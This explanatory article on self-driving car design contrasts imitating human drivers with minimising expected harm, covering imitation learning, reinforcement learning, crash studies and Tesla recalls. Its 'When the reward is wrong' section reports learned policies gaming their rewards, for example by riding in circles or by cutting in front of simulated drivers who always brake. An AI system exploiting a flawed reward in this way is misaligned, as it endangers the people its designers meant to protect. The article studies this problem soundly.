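# Designing self-driving cars to reduce risk rather than imitate human drivers

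## What an automated driver does and what it can be told to aim for

An automated driver is the set of sensors, software and controls that steers, accelerates and brakes a self-driving car through traffic without a person's help. By 2026, driverless taxis were an ordinary commercial service in some cities. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had passed 200 million driverless miles, as Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla and Pony.ai, a company founded in 2016, also run taxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

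Designers of automated drivers have to decide what counts as driving well. They could aim for the car to do what a good human driver would do, or to reduce expected harm while still making the trip, even where a person would act differently. The two aims overlap a great deal, but they differ in some ordinary situations, such as driving next to a stopped bus.

### One second of driving

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 mph along a city street and a bus has pulled in at a stop ahead. The car will travel 13.4 metres in the next second. According to Waymo (2020), every driver has to answer four questions: where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next, and what to do.

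An automated driver first works out where it is. Waymo maps each new area in advance, down to the kerbs and crosswalks, and the software matches live sensor readings against that map because a GPS signal can fade. The readings come from cameras, lidar and radar. Lidar measures distance and shape by timing laser pulses as they bounce back. Radar measures distance and speed, and works well in rain and fog. Tesla's cars use only cameras.

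Next, the software turns the raw readings into a list of objects, each with a position and a speed. The list includes a stationary bus, a cyclist behind it and two people on the pavement. The bus hides a strip of road in front of it, so the list leaves out anyone who may be there.

The software then predicts several possible paths for the bus, which may stay put or pull out, and for the cyclist, who may wait or swing round it. The planner compares possible paths and speeds for the car and picks one that allows for all these possibilities. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a paper on planning around things the car cannot see, the planner makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds, and each plan covers the next 5 seconds. At 30 mph, that means a new plan every 2.7 metres, each covering about 67 metres of road. The car follows only the first 0.2 seconds of each plan before the next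 one replaces it.

The last stage, control, turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that screens proposed paths before this stage. It tests every path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Some companies combine most of these stages into one neural network. In his talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described such a network, which takes in camera video and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. He estimated that roughly two billion units of input, for 30 seconds of context, are reduced to about two units of output. Engineers can still prompt the network to report objects or traffic lights, which helps with debugging,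 but the car does not need those reports to drive. Waymo also trains its components together, but it keeps an explicit layer of objects and road layout between them, partly so that the safety check has something definite to examine, as Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. Engineers use the term "driving policy" for the rule or network that, in either design, turns what the car perceives into what it does next.

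### Driver assistance, driverless operation and the operating domain

Engineers and regulators sort these systems by the levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (driving without limits on place or conditions). Two of these levels matter most when choosing what the system should aim for.

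A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road, supervises the feature and does the rest of the driving. A Level 3 feature does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 feature does all the driving and must also handle system failures and conditions it wasn't built for. In SAE International's example, a driverless car has a system failure in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. A Level 4 car may still ask a person for advice. If it stops for a large object in its lane, a remote assistant can look through the cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed, while the automated driver continues to do the driving.

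The level of automation applies to the feature in use, not to the car or the brand. Tesla, for example, sells owners a "Full Self-Driving" feature that requires constant human supervision, as Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan*. But in some cities its robotaxis carry passengers with no safety monitor on board, and Fort Worth became the seventh of these in November 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026).

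Every Level 4 system also has an operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which its makers designed it. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, only in daylight and never above 25 mph. A narrow domain makes a system easier to engineer but worsens the service. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) reports a rider's account of the trip, which took that long because the robotaxi could not use highways. Safety claims also depend on the domain, since a good record on city streets is little evidence of safety on a motorway in fog.

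The choice of goal matters more when there is no human backup. At Level 2, a person is there to catch the occasional foolish mistake by a policy that handles nearly everything, but at Level 4 nobody is. In *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model*, the company argues that a driverless system that drives better than people in almost every case but goes wrong in the rest is still not good enough.

### Two goals and one stopped bus

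Engineers who want a car to drive like a good human driver usually use imitation learning, which trains the policy to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Elluswamy argues for learning from people because human preferences are very hard to write down as code. His example is a two-way road with a large puddle on the car's side. Going around it means entering the oncoming lane, which a car should normally avoid but which is plainly sensible when the view is clear and no traffic is coming. Nobody has a good number for weighing the puddle against the oncoming lane, but a network trained on thousands of such choices by people may not need one.

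The alternative goal does need numbers. Risk, in this sense, is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over the outcomes:

R(a) = Σ P(i | a) × S(i)

Here *a* is an action the car could take, P(i | a) is the chance of harmful outcome *i* if the car takes it, and S(i) is how bad that outcome would be. The planner compares the actions that still get the passengers where they are going and prefers the one with the lowest total. The requirement to get them there is needed because a parked car has almost no risk. Somebody has to decide how much delay to accept for how much safety, which is the kind of value judgement that Elluswamy says is hard to codify. Designers who aim to reduce risk still have to make that judgement, but they have to put their answer where other people can inspect it.

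The bus in this example is a city bus, since special traffic laws apply to a school bus with its lights flashing. Many competent drivers would pass the city bus at close to the speed of traffic, perhaps drifting a little to one side. On nearly every pass nobody steps out, and the habit causes them no trouble.

Suppose that this time somebody does step out from in front of the bus, 10 metres ahead of the car. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes very hard, at 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 mph covers 6.7 metres before it starts braking and hits the pedestrian at about 25 mph. To stop a metre short, it would have to be travelling at no more than about 19 mph when the person appears. Slowing down beforehand adds a second or two to every such trip, and almost always nobody steps out. Slowing may well be worthwhile under a risk calculation, but a policy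 that copies the average driver will slow only if the average driver does.

The reaction time, the braking limit and the one-metre gap come from *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), whose rule-based "expert" driver handles this kind of scene. The expert begins at the speed in the original recording and slows to a safe speed before any pedestrian is visible. It approaches in the same way in a paired control scenario, so it is not slowing in reaction to a particular person. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* describes a similar test, with a stationary vehicle hidden behind the crest of a hill. A planner that checks its paths only against obstacles it has detected cannot stop in time once the vehicle comes into view, but a version that allows for the hidden stretch of road can. Both tests are simulations of situations that the researchers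 chose, so they show how the logic works but don't measure how often it would save anyone.

Good human drivers also slow down when their view is blocked. In March 2017, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, was passing two lanes of stalled traffic at 38 mph in a 40 mph zone when a driver who could not see the Uber's lane turned left across the stalled lanes and hit it. The World Economic Forum's *Why self-driving cars must become the ultimate defensive drivers* points out that a person might have noticed the blocked view and slowed down. The Uber obeyed the speed limit, but it neither drove like a good human driver nor kept the risk low. Imitating human drivers and reducing risk lead to different driving mainly where ordinary drivers habitually take a small risk that nearly always turns out fine.

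Regulators have so far declined to choose between a human benchmark and a risk standard. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver and the manufacturer to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A car that passes the bus at 30 mph might meet the first requirement, but it would be debatable whether it met the second. The United Nations (2026) received the related draft regulation on 28 July and then circulated it. The regulation counts as adopted unless treaty members block it within six months, a period that had not ended by early December.

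### Defensive driving and predator-style strategies

Slowing for the bus is defensive driving, which means keeping enough space, time and visibility to avoid a crash even when others make mistakes. Waymo (2019) applied the term to its own cars and gave the example of a cyclist approaching a parked trailer. The software predicts that the cyclist will leave the bike lane to get past it.

Driving defensively does not mean driving timidly, as Edwin Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, argued in Axios' *"Do no harm" is a poor standard for self-driving cars*. A car that brakes sharply for a light turning red, with a fast-moving vehicle close behind, avoids one danger but creates another. A proper sum of risks includes both dangers, including harm to people outside the car.

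A predator-style strategy means picking a target and closing in on it, or making progress by forcing others to give way. The phrase is not a standard engineering term, and it covers some very different things. It can describe a sensor that follows one object at the expense of the rest of the scene. It can also describe a simulated driver or pedestrian who tries to hit the car, which engineers use in planning and testing to find the car's weaknesses. This should make the real car safer. The World Economic Forum article urged testers to treat other vehicles as adversaries for this reason, and Elluswamy showed a recorded street scene that Tesla had altered so that a neighbouring car cut across the Tesla's path.

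The label can also describe how a real car treats real people, for instance by creeping into a crosswalk until the pedestrians stop. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) described Waymo cars that appeared to bend traffic laws and grow impatient with pedestrians. One San Francisco rider told the paper that the cars get closer to other cars than a human driver would. The rider preferred the new behavior, having once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture.

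### Who leans which way

Pony.ai rejects imitation most bluntly, writing that for driverless cars "the goal was never to mimic humans" but to drive safely, comfortably and efficiently. Waymo talks about planning for the safest outcome and insists on its independent safety check. Tesla leans towards human judgement. "Self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems," Elluswamy wrote in a post quoted by Teslarati, arguing that a car that learns from human driving also learns human priorities. Axios groups Wayve and Waabi with Tesla as developers of single-network systems, which the companies describe as capable of humanlike reasoning.

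All of these companies have a commercial interest in their claims. Axios noted that Waymo's long head start gives it an advantage under the safety standards it recommends, and Pony.ai, which claims that only driverless fleets produce the most valuable data, operates such fleets.

In practice, these companies also mix approaches more than their slogans suggest. Waymo relied heavily on recordings of human driving in its earlier years, and the software that now grades its cars scores them on smoothness and comfort as well as safety. Tesla has built a simulator that Elluswamy recommends for reinforcement learning, which trains a driving policy by trial and error, rewarding or penalizing the results of its actions. The policy drives for long stretches while engineers check that it doesn't hit anything. Even Tiancheng Lou, Pony.ai's technology chief, grants in *From Teaching AI to Working With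 It* that human driving data can quickly bring a system close to human-level performance, though he complains that the system also picks up human drivers' bad habits.

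## Copying human drivers, and training on outcomes instead

In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, estimated that self-driving cars would prevent about a third of crashes if they perceived the road better than people but made the same decisions. Most of the remaining crashes came from drivers' choices or their wrong predictions of what others would do, and a car that copies people could repeat those mistakes.

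IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes the method. The researchers read the case files of more than 5,000 police-reported crashes from a federal survey. In every case at least one vehicle needed towing and somebody called the emergency medical services. They sorted the drivers' errors into five categories:

- Sensing and perceiving: distraction, a blocked view, or recognizing a hazard too late.
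- Predicting: misjudging a gap, another vehicle's speed, or what another road user was about to do.
- Planning and deciding: driving too fast or too slowly for the conditions, driving aggressively, or following too closely.
- Execution and performance: choosing the wrong evasive manoeuvre, or overcorrecting.
- Incapacitation: alcohol, drugs, a medical emergency, or falling asleep.

The team then imagined that every vehicle on the road drove itself. It assumed these vehicles would prevent crashes caused only by sensing errors (23% of the sample) and crashes with an incapacitated driver (another 10%). According to IIHS's *Status Report* (2020), which dates the crashes to 2005–07, poor driving decisions, including speeding and misjudging other drivers' intentions, accounted for 61% of the sample, vehicle failures for 2% and unknown causes for 4%.

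The 23% excludes crashes with mixed causes, such as one where the driver was fiddling with the radio and also speeding, because a car with perfect perception would still have been speeding. This exclusion may understate the benefit of self-driving cars, since a computer that notices a hazard sooner would presumably avoid some of these crashes, or at least hit things more slowly. But the estimate also assumes sensors and software that never fail, which is generous. Jessica Cicchino, who co-wrote the study, said in Transport Topics' *Study* that even cars that react faster than people won't always react instantaneously.

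Planning and deciding errors contributed to about 40% of the crashes, and many of these errors were deliberate. IIHS therefore wanted designers to put safety ahead of riders' preferences when they conflict, for instance by having cars drive more slowly than a person would near pedestrians or in poor visibility.

According to Fudzilla, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, disputed the study's assumption that automated cars could prevent only crashes due to perception errors and incapacitation. By its reading of the study's figures, 72% of the crashes were avoidable once those from speeding and breaking traffic laws were included. It argued that nobody would program a self-driving car to speed or to take the risks that people take.

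IIHS and the consortium disagree less than they seem to. IIHS said that most crashes would remain if the cars drove like people, and the consortium replied that they wouldn't. The 72% figure therefore depends on each company designing its cars to drive differently from people.

### Rolling stops, red lights and school zones

Four months later, Tesla released software that did make cars break a traffic law by design. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) describes the "rolling stop", which let cars with a test version of Full Self-Driving pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without halting. The feature worked only if the owner had switched it on, the car was approaching at less than 5.6 mph, visibility was good, the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

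Tesla met the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the feature in 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused.

Many drivers roll through all-way stops, but a full stop gives a car another moment to notice someone it missed. Tesla's conditions for rolling through protect only people the car has detected. A designer who works from expected harm might still defend the habit, because a car doing 5.6 mph stops in about 1.6 metres with the half-second reaction and hard braking assumed in the bus example. Tesla's engineers wrote the rolling-stop feature as an explicit list of conditions, so a human habit can get into a car without machine learning.

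Fortune (2023) reported that a larger recall a year later covered all 362,758 cars with the test software, which could go straight from a turn-only lane and fail to stop completely or follow speed limits.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations under Full Self-Driving, this time covering about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and nobody killed. Most reports described cars going through red lights or entering oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since fixed the problem there. By 3 December, NHTSA cited 62 complaints, 14 mandatory crash reports and 4 media reports, and was also asking about railway crossings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Tesla (2026) obtained an extension to 23 February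 for some of its answers, saying staff still had to review 8,313 records by hand.

The inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall when Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) described it in September 2026. Electrek explains that the Tesla inquiry that moved up a stage in March 2026 is a separate case about poor visibility.

The red-light cases are weak evidence that the software copied bad drivers. Some of the cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the intersection, which few people do on purpose. According to Sina's article, this suggests that the system saw the light and made the wrong decision. NHTSA's opening document doesn't include that conclusion, and a car that stopped and then misread the light would look the same from outside.

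Speeding is more plausibly a habit copied from human drivers. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents, none of them a crash, and estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles. Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) reports that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition. Relying less on imitation doesn't guarantee lawful driving either. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) notes that two federal agencies have investigated Waymo cars that failed to slow fully or stop for school buses.

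### How a car learns by imitation

Imitation learning starts with recordings of people driving cars fitted with sensors. At each instant, the software stores what the car detected, *s*, and what the driver did, *a*. The action is often stored as a short path, the series of positions the car passed through over the next few seconds.

Engineers then build a neural network, π, with adjustable weights, θ. They also choose a loss function, a number that grows as the network's answer departs from the driver's. A simple version for N recorded examples is the average squared distance between the two:

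L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖π_θ(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Training runs the network on batches of examples and adjusts its weights slightly after each batch to lower L. After millions of examples, the network's paths are close to the human ones. Engineers call this basic form of imitation learning "behaviour cloning".

The formula measures only how far the network's output is from what the human driver did. If the driver passed the stopped bus at 30 mph, proposing 28 mph gives the same loss as proposing 32 mph, although the slower speed is safer. Similarly, passing a cyclist half a metre closer than the driver did gives the same loss as passing half a metre farther away. The formula has no term for collisions, so the network avoids them only because the drivers in the recordings nearly always did.

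Squared distance causes another problem when good drivers differ. If half of them pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right, the path with the lowest average loss runs over the branch. Designers can avoid this by having the network give probabilities for several paths and training it to put a high probability on the one the driver took. This network can represent both choices, but it also learns how often people drive too fast or follow too closely.

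In 2018, Aviral Shrivastava, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objected that companies were teaching cars with fallible human drivers and that the cars were mirroring unsafe behaviour, according to Claims Journal. His example was the Uber test car that had just killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Shrivastava thought that the car, like many people, had assumed the road was empty where it could not see. A safety-focused car would have assumed there was an obstacle in the dark and slowed down.

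The objection is sound, but the example turned out to be a poor one. IIHS later reported that the car's software did detect Herzberg but had trouble identifying her, failed to predict that she would cross, and then chose the wrong evasive manoeuvre. IIHS did not trace these errors of prediction and execution to a human habit.

Designers can also keep imitation but copy fewer bad habits, either by leaving out recordings of careless driving or by choosing a demonstrator other than a person. One good candidate is the rule-based expert in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, which slows down before any pedestrian is visible.

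### Small errors that grow, and cues that mislead

A network can match human drivers closely on recordings and still drive badly. A recording continues the same way whatever the network outputs, but on the road each action changes the car's next sensor readings. Suppose the car drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb. Attentive people rarely drift, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover. The network's next action is a little worse, which puts the car in a situation even less like the training data, and the error grows.

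Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the car is in familiar territory, and let T be the number of steps in the drive. If the car recovers immediately from each mistake, it should expect about εT bad steps. In the worst case it never recovers, so a mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps can then reach roughly

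ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

A car that makes a decision every 0.2 seconds takes 300 steps in a one-minute drive. If it makes a mistake once in every 10,000 steps and recovers at once, it averages 0.03 bad steps in that minute. If it never recovers, it averages about 4.5, or 150 times as many. Real cars fall in between, since a lane-keeping system will often pull the car back. But the calculation explains why a good score on recordings is weak evidence of how a car will perform on a long drive.

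Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The learner drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation it encountered, and engineers add these corrections to the training data. With enough rounds, the worst-case total error grows in proportion to the length of the drive rather than its square. The method is awkward for cars because it requires letting a half-trained policy make mistakes in traffic, and the expert has to judge the right steering angle without controlling the wheel.

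The other common failure is learning the wrong cue, which more data doesn't necessarily fix. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine describe it in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). If the training images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the network can predict braking very accurately by watching the light, and has little need to learn about pedestrians. Once the network is driving, however, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it may never start to brake. Removing the dashboard from the images would improve the driving, even though it would worsen the training score.

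The car's own recent speed can mislead a network in the same way. Drivers who are slowing down usually keep slowing down, and drivers who have stopped usually stay stopped for the next fraction of a second. A network that relies on this pattern can do well on recordings but fail to move at a green light when it is driving the car.

### Waymo's move beyond pure imitation

Waymo researchers ran into both failures early on. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale trained a network on about 26 million examples, or roughly 60 days of continuous driving. The network received simple overhead pictures rather than raw camera images. These covered an area 80 metres square and showed the road layout, traffic lights, speed limit, planned route, other road users and the car's own recent positions. From them, the network predicted where the car should go next.

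A network trained by plain imitation did not drive well enough. In the recordings, the car's recent positions always showed it already slowing down for a stop sign, so the network might learn to stop only when it had that cue. The team therefore hid the past positions in half of the training examples, so that the network had to use the scene itself to determine when to stop.

To deal with drift, the researchers altered the recordings. They moved the car off the human driver's path at one point and drew a smooth route back to it, which gave the network examples of recovery that the original recordings lacked. Some of the altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles, so the researchers added terms to the loss that penalized leaving the road or overlapping another object. For a random share of the examples, they also switched off the imitation term, so that only the other terms counted.

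In simulated tests, such as getting around a parked car, the version with these changes did better than plain imitation, and the team later used the network to drive a real car. The method was no longer pure imitation, because its loss included a direct penalty for collisions. But the network still learned from altered recordings rather than from the consequences of its own driving.

Yiren Lu, Justin Fu, George Tucker and colleagues took that further step in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), also largely a Waymo project. They used more than 100,000 miles of human city driving and combined imitation with reinforcement learning in a simulator. In simplified form, training raises the value of

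E[Q(s, a)] + λ E[log π(a_human | s)]

Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. The second term is large when the policy gives a high probability to what the human driver did, and λ sets the weight of that term. The reward was simple, with penalties for colliding and for leaving the road.

The team sorted its test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone performed well in easy scenes, which the recordings covered well. In the hardest scenes, the combined method cut failures by more than 38%. One would expect this from the loss function, because human recordings are mostly ordinary driving, with very little information about what to do half a second before a crash.

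### How training on outcomes works

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator because the policy learns partly from collisions, which would be dangerous on real roads. The simulator puts the car in a scene, and the policy chooses an action. The simulator then advances the scene by a fraction of a second and gives a reward, which may be negative. These steps repeat throughout the drive. After many drives, the training software makes an action more likely if it led to a higher total reward than expected, and less likely if it led to a lower one.

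Because the policy meets the results of its own errors, it gets plenty of practice at recovering from them. This is the main technical advantage over imitation. It also means that the designers have to say what they want. A typical reward for one step might be

r = w₁ × progress − w₂ × collision − w₃ × leaving the road − w₄ × running a red light − w₅ × harsh braking

The weights, w₁ to w₅, set how much each term counts. The policy learns to maximize the sum of these rewards over the drive, usually counting later ones slightly less.

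Apple researchers tested how far this could go with no human driving data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner, David Hafner, Alex Hertzberg and colleagues built a simulator called Gigaflow and trained a single policy in it by self-play, with copies of the policy driving among each other. The copies drove at random at first, but as they improved, each had more skilled drivers around it. The researchers also varied the reward weights among the simulated drivers, so that the policy had to deal with both impatient and cautious drivers.

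The policy covered 1.6 billion kilometres in training. A single machine with eight graphics processors could simulate 42 years of driving in an hour. Although the policy had never trained on human driving, it beat the best earlier systems on three independent driving benchmarks, including tests built from recordings of real traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

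That is strong evidence that a car can learn competent driving without copying anyone, but much weaker evidence about how often a real car would crash. The policy worked from a tidy description of the road and the objects nearby, so it did not have to find a pedestrian in a dark camera image. Gigaflow's traffic also consisted of drivers trained in the same way, unlike the people on a real street.

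Another self-play project shows why test scores should be converted into driving time. In *Building Reliable Sim Driving Agents by Scaling Self-Play* (2025), Daphne Cornelisse, Aarav Pandya, Kevin Joseph and colleagues tested their drivers on 10,000 recorded scenes not used in training. The drivers reached their goals 99.8% of the time, and collided or left the road in fewer than 0.8% of scenes. Each scene lasts about nine seconds, so a failure rate of 0.8% would mean one failure in every 125 scenes, or roughly one every 19 minutes. The scenes are busier than average, and the researchers wanted realistic traffic for simulators, not a finished robotaxi, but drivers with these scores would still be far from safe in a real car.

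### Adding outcomes to imitation

Most developers would rather keep their human recordings, and some of the most promising research combines them with training on outcomes. *RAD* (2025), by Hao Gao, Shaoyu Chen, Bo Jiang and colleagues, addresses a problem with training on recorded camera images. If the policy steers away from the recorded path, the images no longer show what the car would see. The team used recorded drives to build photorealistic three-dimensional copies of streets, so it could render the camera's view wherever the car went.

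Their policy first learned from human drivers and then practised in these streets, with penalties for hitting moving or stationary objects and for straying too far from the human driver's position and heading. Imitation continued during the second stage to keep the driving natural. In streets it had not seen before, the policy collided about a third as often as policies trained by imitation alone. The comparison is fairer than most because all the policies drove from images and their actions affected what happened next. However, the other vehicles in such reconstructions largely repeat their recorded movements.

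Other researchers use human judgement as the reward. Luke Rowe, Rodrigue de Schaetzen, Roger Girgis and colleagues won Waymo's 2025 competition for driving from camera images with *Poutine* (2025). They trained a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, to continue recorded drives. They then improved it by reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 moments for which people had scored alternative paths. This is only loosely training on outcomes, because the policy learns to choose paths that human raters approve of, which are not always the ones with the lowest expected harm.

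The companies also combine the two methods, so in practice they disagree about how much the policy should still imitate human drivers once it has begun to learn from its own results.

### When the reward is wrong

A policy trained on outcomes learns whatever behavior its reward function favors. If the penalty for a crash is too small, the policy will drive faster even when that causes more crashes. It may learn to stay parked if the expected penalty for driving outweighs the reward.

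In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), W. Bradley Knox, Alessandro Allievi, Holger Banzhaf and colleagues devised a check for how often a policy could crash before a given reward function would rate it worse than not driving at all. For example, if a reward function gives one point per metre and deducts 1,000 points for a crash, a car that crashes every two kilometres earns 2,000 points and loses 1,000, so it still scores higher than a parked car. The researchers applied the check to nine published reward functions and found that none required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

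The same thing can happen less obviously with the stopped bus. Suppose that slowing down adds 1.5 seconds to the trip, that the reward function deducts one point per second of delay, and that somebody steps into the car's path on one pass in 100,000. Slowing down then earns a higher expected reward only if the penalty for hitting the person is more than 150,000 points. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the policy will learn to pass the bus at full speed, just like the average driver, even though it has never seen a human drive.

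How often danger appears in the simulator matters as much as the size of the penalty. If a pedestrian appears on one pass in 100,000, a million simulated passes include only about ten pedestrians, which gives the policy little to learn from. Designers therefore make rare dangers more common, sometimes with adversarial scenarios, which are test situations built or selected because they are likely to make the car fail. If the pedestrian appears on one pass in 100 instead, even the 1,000-point penalty is enough to make the policy slow down. But unless the designers correct for the change, the policy will behave as though streets were a thousand times more dangerous than they are, and the car may crawl past every parked van.

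Extra reward terms can also backfire. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an early example in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. In driving, a bonus for staying in the centre of the lane can discourage a car from giving a cyclist more room.

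Bernhard Jaeger, Daniel Dauner, Jens Beißwenger and colleagues argue in *CaRL* (2025) for a reward with fewer terms. Theirs is based mainly on the share of the route that the car completes. Minor violations reduce the reward, and a serious one, such as a collision, ends the drive, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route. When they scaled up training, a widely used, more complicated reward stopped working, while the simple one got better results. After 500 million training samples, the policy scored 91.3 and 90.6 out of 100 on two versions of nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, the best result for a learned planner at the time. Designers still have to decide how careful the car should be, though, and losing the reward for the rest of the route is a small penalty for hitting someone, especially near the end of the trip.

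The simulated road users can also teach a policy the wrong behavior. If they always brake in time, the policy will learn to cut in front of them, because doing so saves a few seconds and carries no penalty. It can learn this predatory strategy without any engineer intending it. Penalizing only collisions won't discourage it, because the other driver's hard braking prevents the collision. The designers need to penalize the near miss, or the braking that the car forces on others.

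### What human data still supplies

Elluswamy's puddle is one of many cases in which good driving depends on common sense. Others include reading a road worker's hand signal, leaving a gap for a car trying to get out of a driveway, and knowing that a ball rolling into the street may have a child behind it. Designers would never finish writing a reward term and setting a weight for every such case, but recordings of human drivers already show how to handle them.

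Training on human data also makes a car easier for other people to predict. Drivers guess what the cars around them will do based on how people drive, so a car that stops where no person would may surprise the driver behind it. Policies trained only alongside copies of themselves can develop conventions that work among the copies but confuse everyone else.

Experimental evidence for this comes from outside driving. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah, Mark Ho and colleagues trained programs to play a cooperative cooking game. Programs trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. Programs trained alongside a model of human play, built from recordings, worked better with people. The game is far simpler than traffic, and road markings, signals and right-of-way rules already settle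 many of the conventions that the programs had to work out. The Apple policy's good results in recorded human traffic also suggest that the problem may be smaller on the road. But drivers in a fixed recording cannot react to a strange manoeuvre, so such tests would miss part of the problem.

A policy may not need much human data to become more predictable. In *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky trained simulated drivers mainly by self-play, with a small penalty for departing from a policy that had learned from 30 minutes of human driving. The simulated drivers reached their goals 93% of the time and collided in 3% of scenes, a collision rate far too high for real roads. But they drove more like the people in the recordings and did better on measures of how well they would coordinate with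 human drivers, particularly in scenes with a lot of interaction.

The same penalty could also pull a policy back towards bad habits. If it applies equally everywhere, it discourages the car from slowing down for the bus just as it discourages a bizarre lane change. Designers can weaken the penalty where human drivers are careless, but they first have to decide which habits are careless, and they can't determine that from the recordings.

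## Human eyes, all-round sensors and sensors that pick targets

A designer can copy a human driver's senses as well as the driver's habits. Tesla's cars rely on cameras and a computer, much as people rely on eyes and a brain, while Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar. The choice of sensors limits the planner, because it can only avoid what the sensors detect or what the software treats as possible.

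### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Miller recounts that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, set out the company's argument at a Tesla event in April 2019. He reminded the audience that they had driven there using only vision and their own neural networks. "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes," he said. He added that people design roads for eyes. Signs, lane markings and traffic lights convey information through shapes and colours, so developers of every self-driving car have to solve vision anyway. Karpathy considered lidar a crutch that gave engineers a false sense of progress.

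Cost was another argument for relying on cameras. According to Miller, a Waymo car in 2019 might have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000. Tesla could therefore put cameras on every car it sold and learn from its customers' driving. It had more than a billion miles of data from cars with its Autopilot driver-assistance system, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has since argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to decide which one to rely on when their readings conflict.

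Human drivers prove that the light reaching two eyes contains enough information for ordinary driving, but a particular camera and computer may not be able to extract as much from it. Human sensing also fails sometimes, and some drivers in the IIHS sample crashed through sensing errors alone. Even if cameras are good enough to match people, a designer who wants to reduce risk further still has to ask whether another sensor would help.

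### How each sensor measures distance, and what defeats it

A camera records the colour and direction of incoming light but not how far the light has travelled, so the software has to infer distance. One way is to compare the views from two cameras. If they are a distance B apart and their lines of sight to an object differ by a small angle θ, in radians, the object is about this far away:

Z ≈ B / θ

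Human eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart. An error of 0.0001 radians in the angle between their lines of sight shifts the estimated distance by about 15 centimetres for an object 10 metres away, and by about 15 metres for an object 100 metres away. At motorway distances, people therefore depend mostly on other cues, such as the apparent size of a familiar object and how fast that size grows. Neural networks can learn these cues from video.

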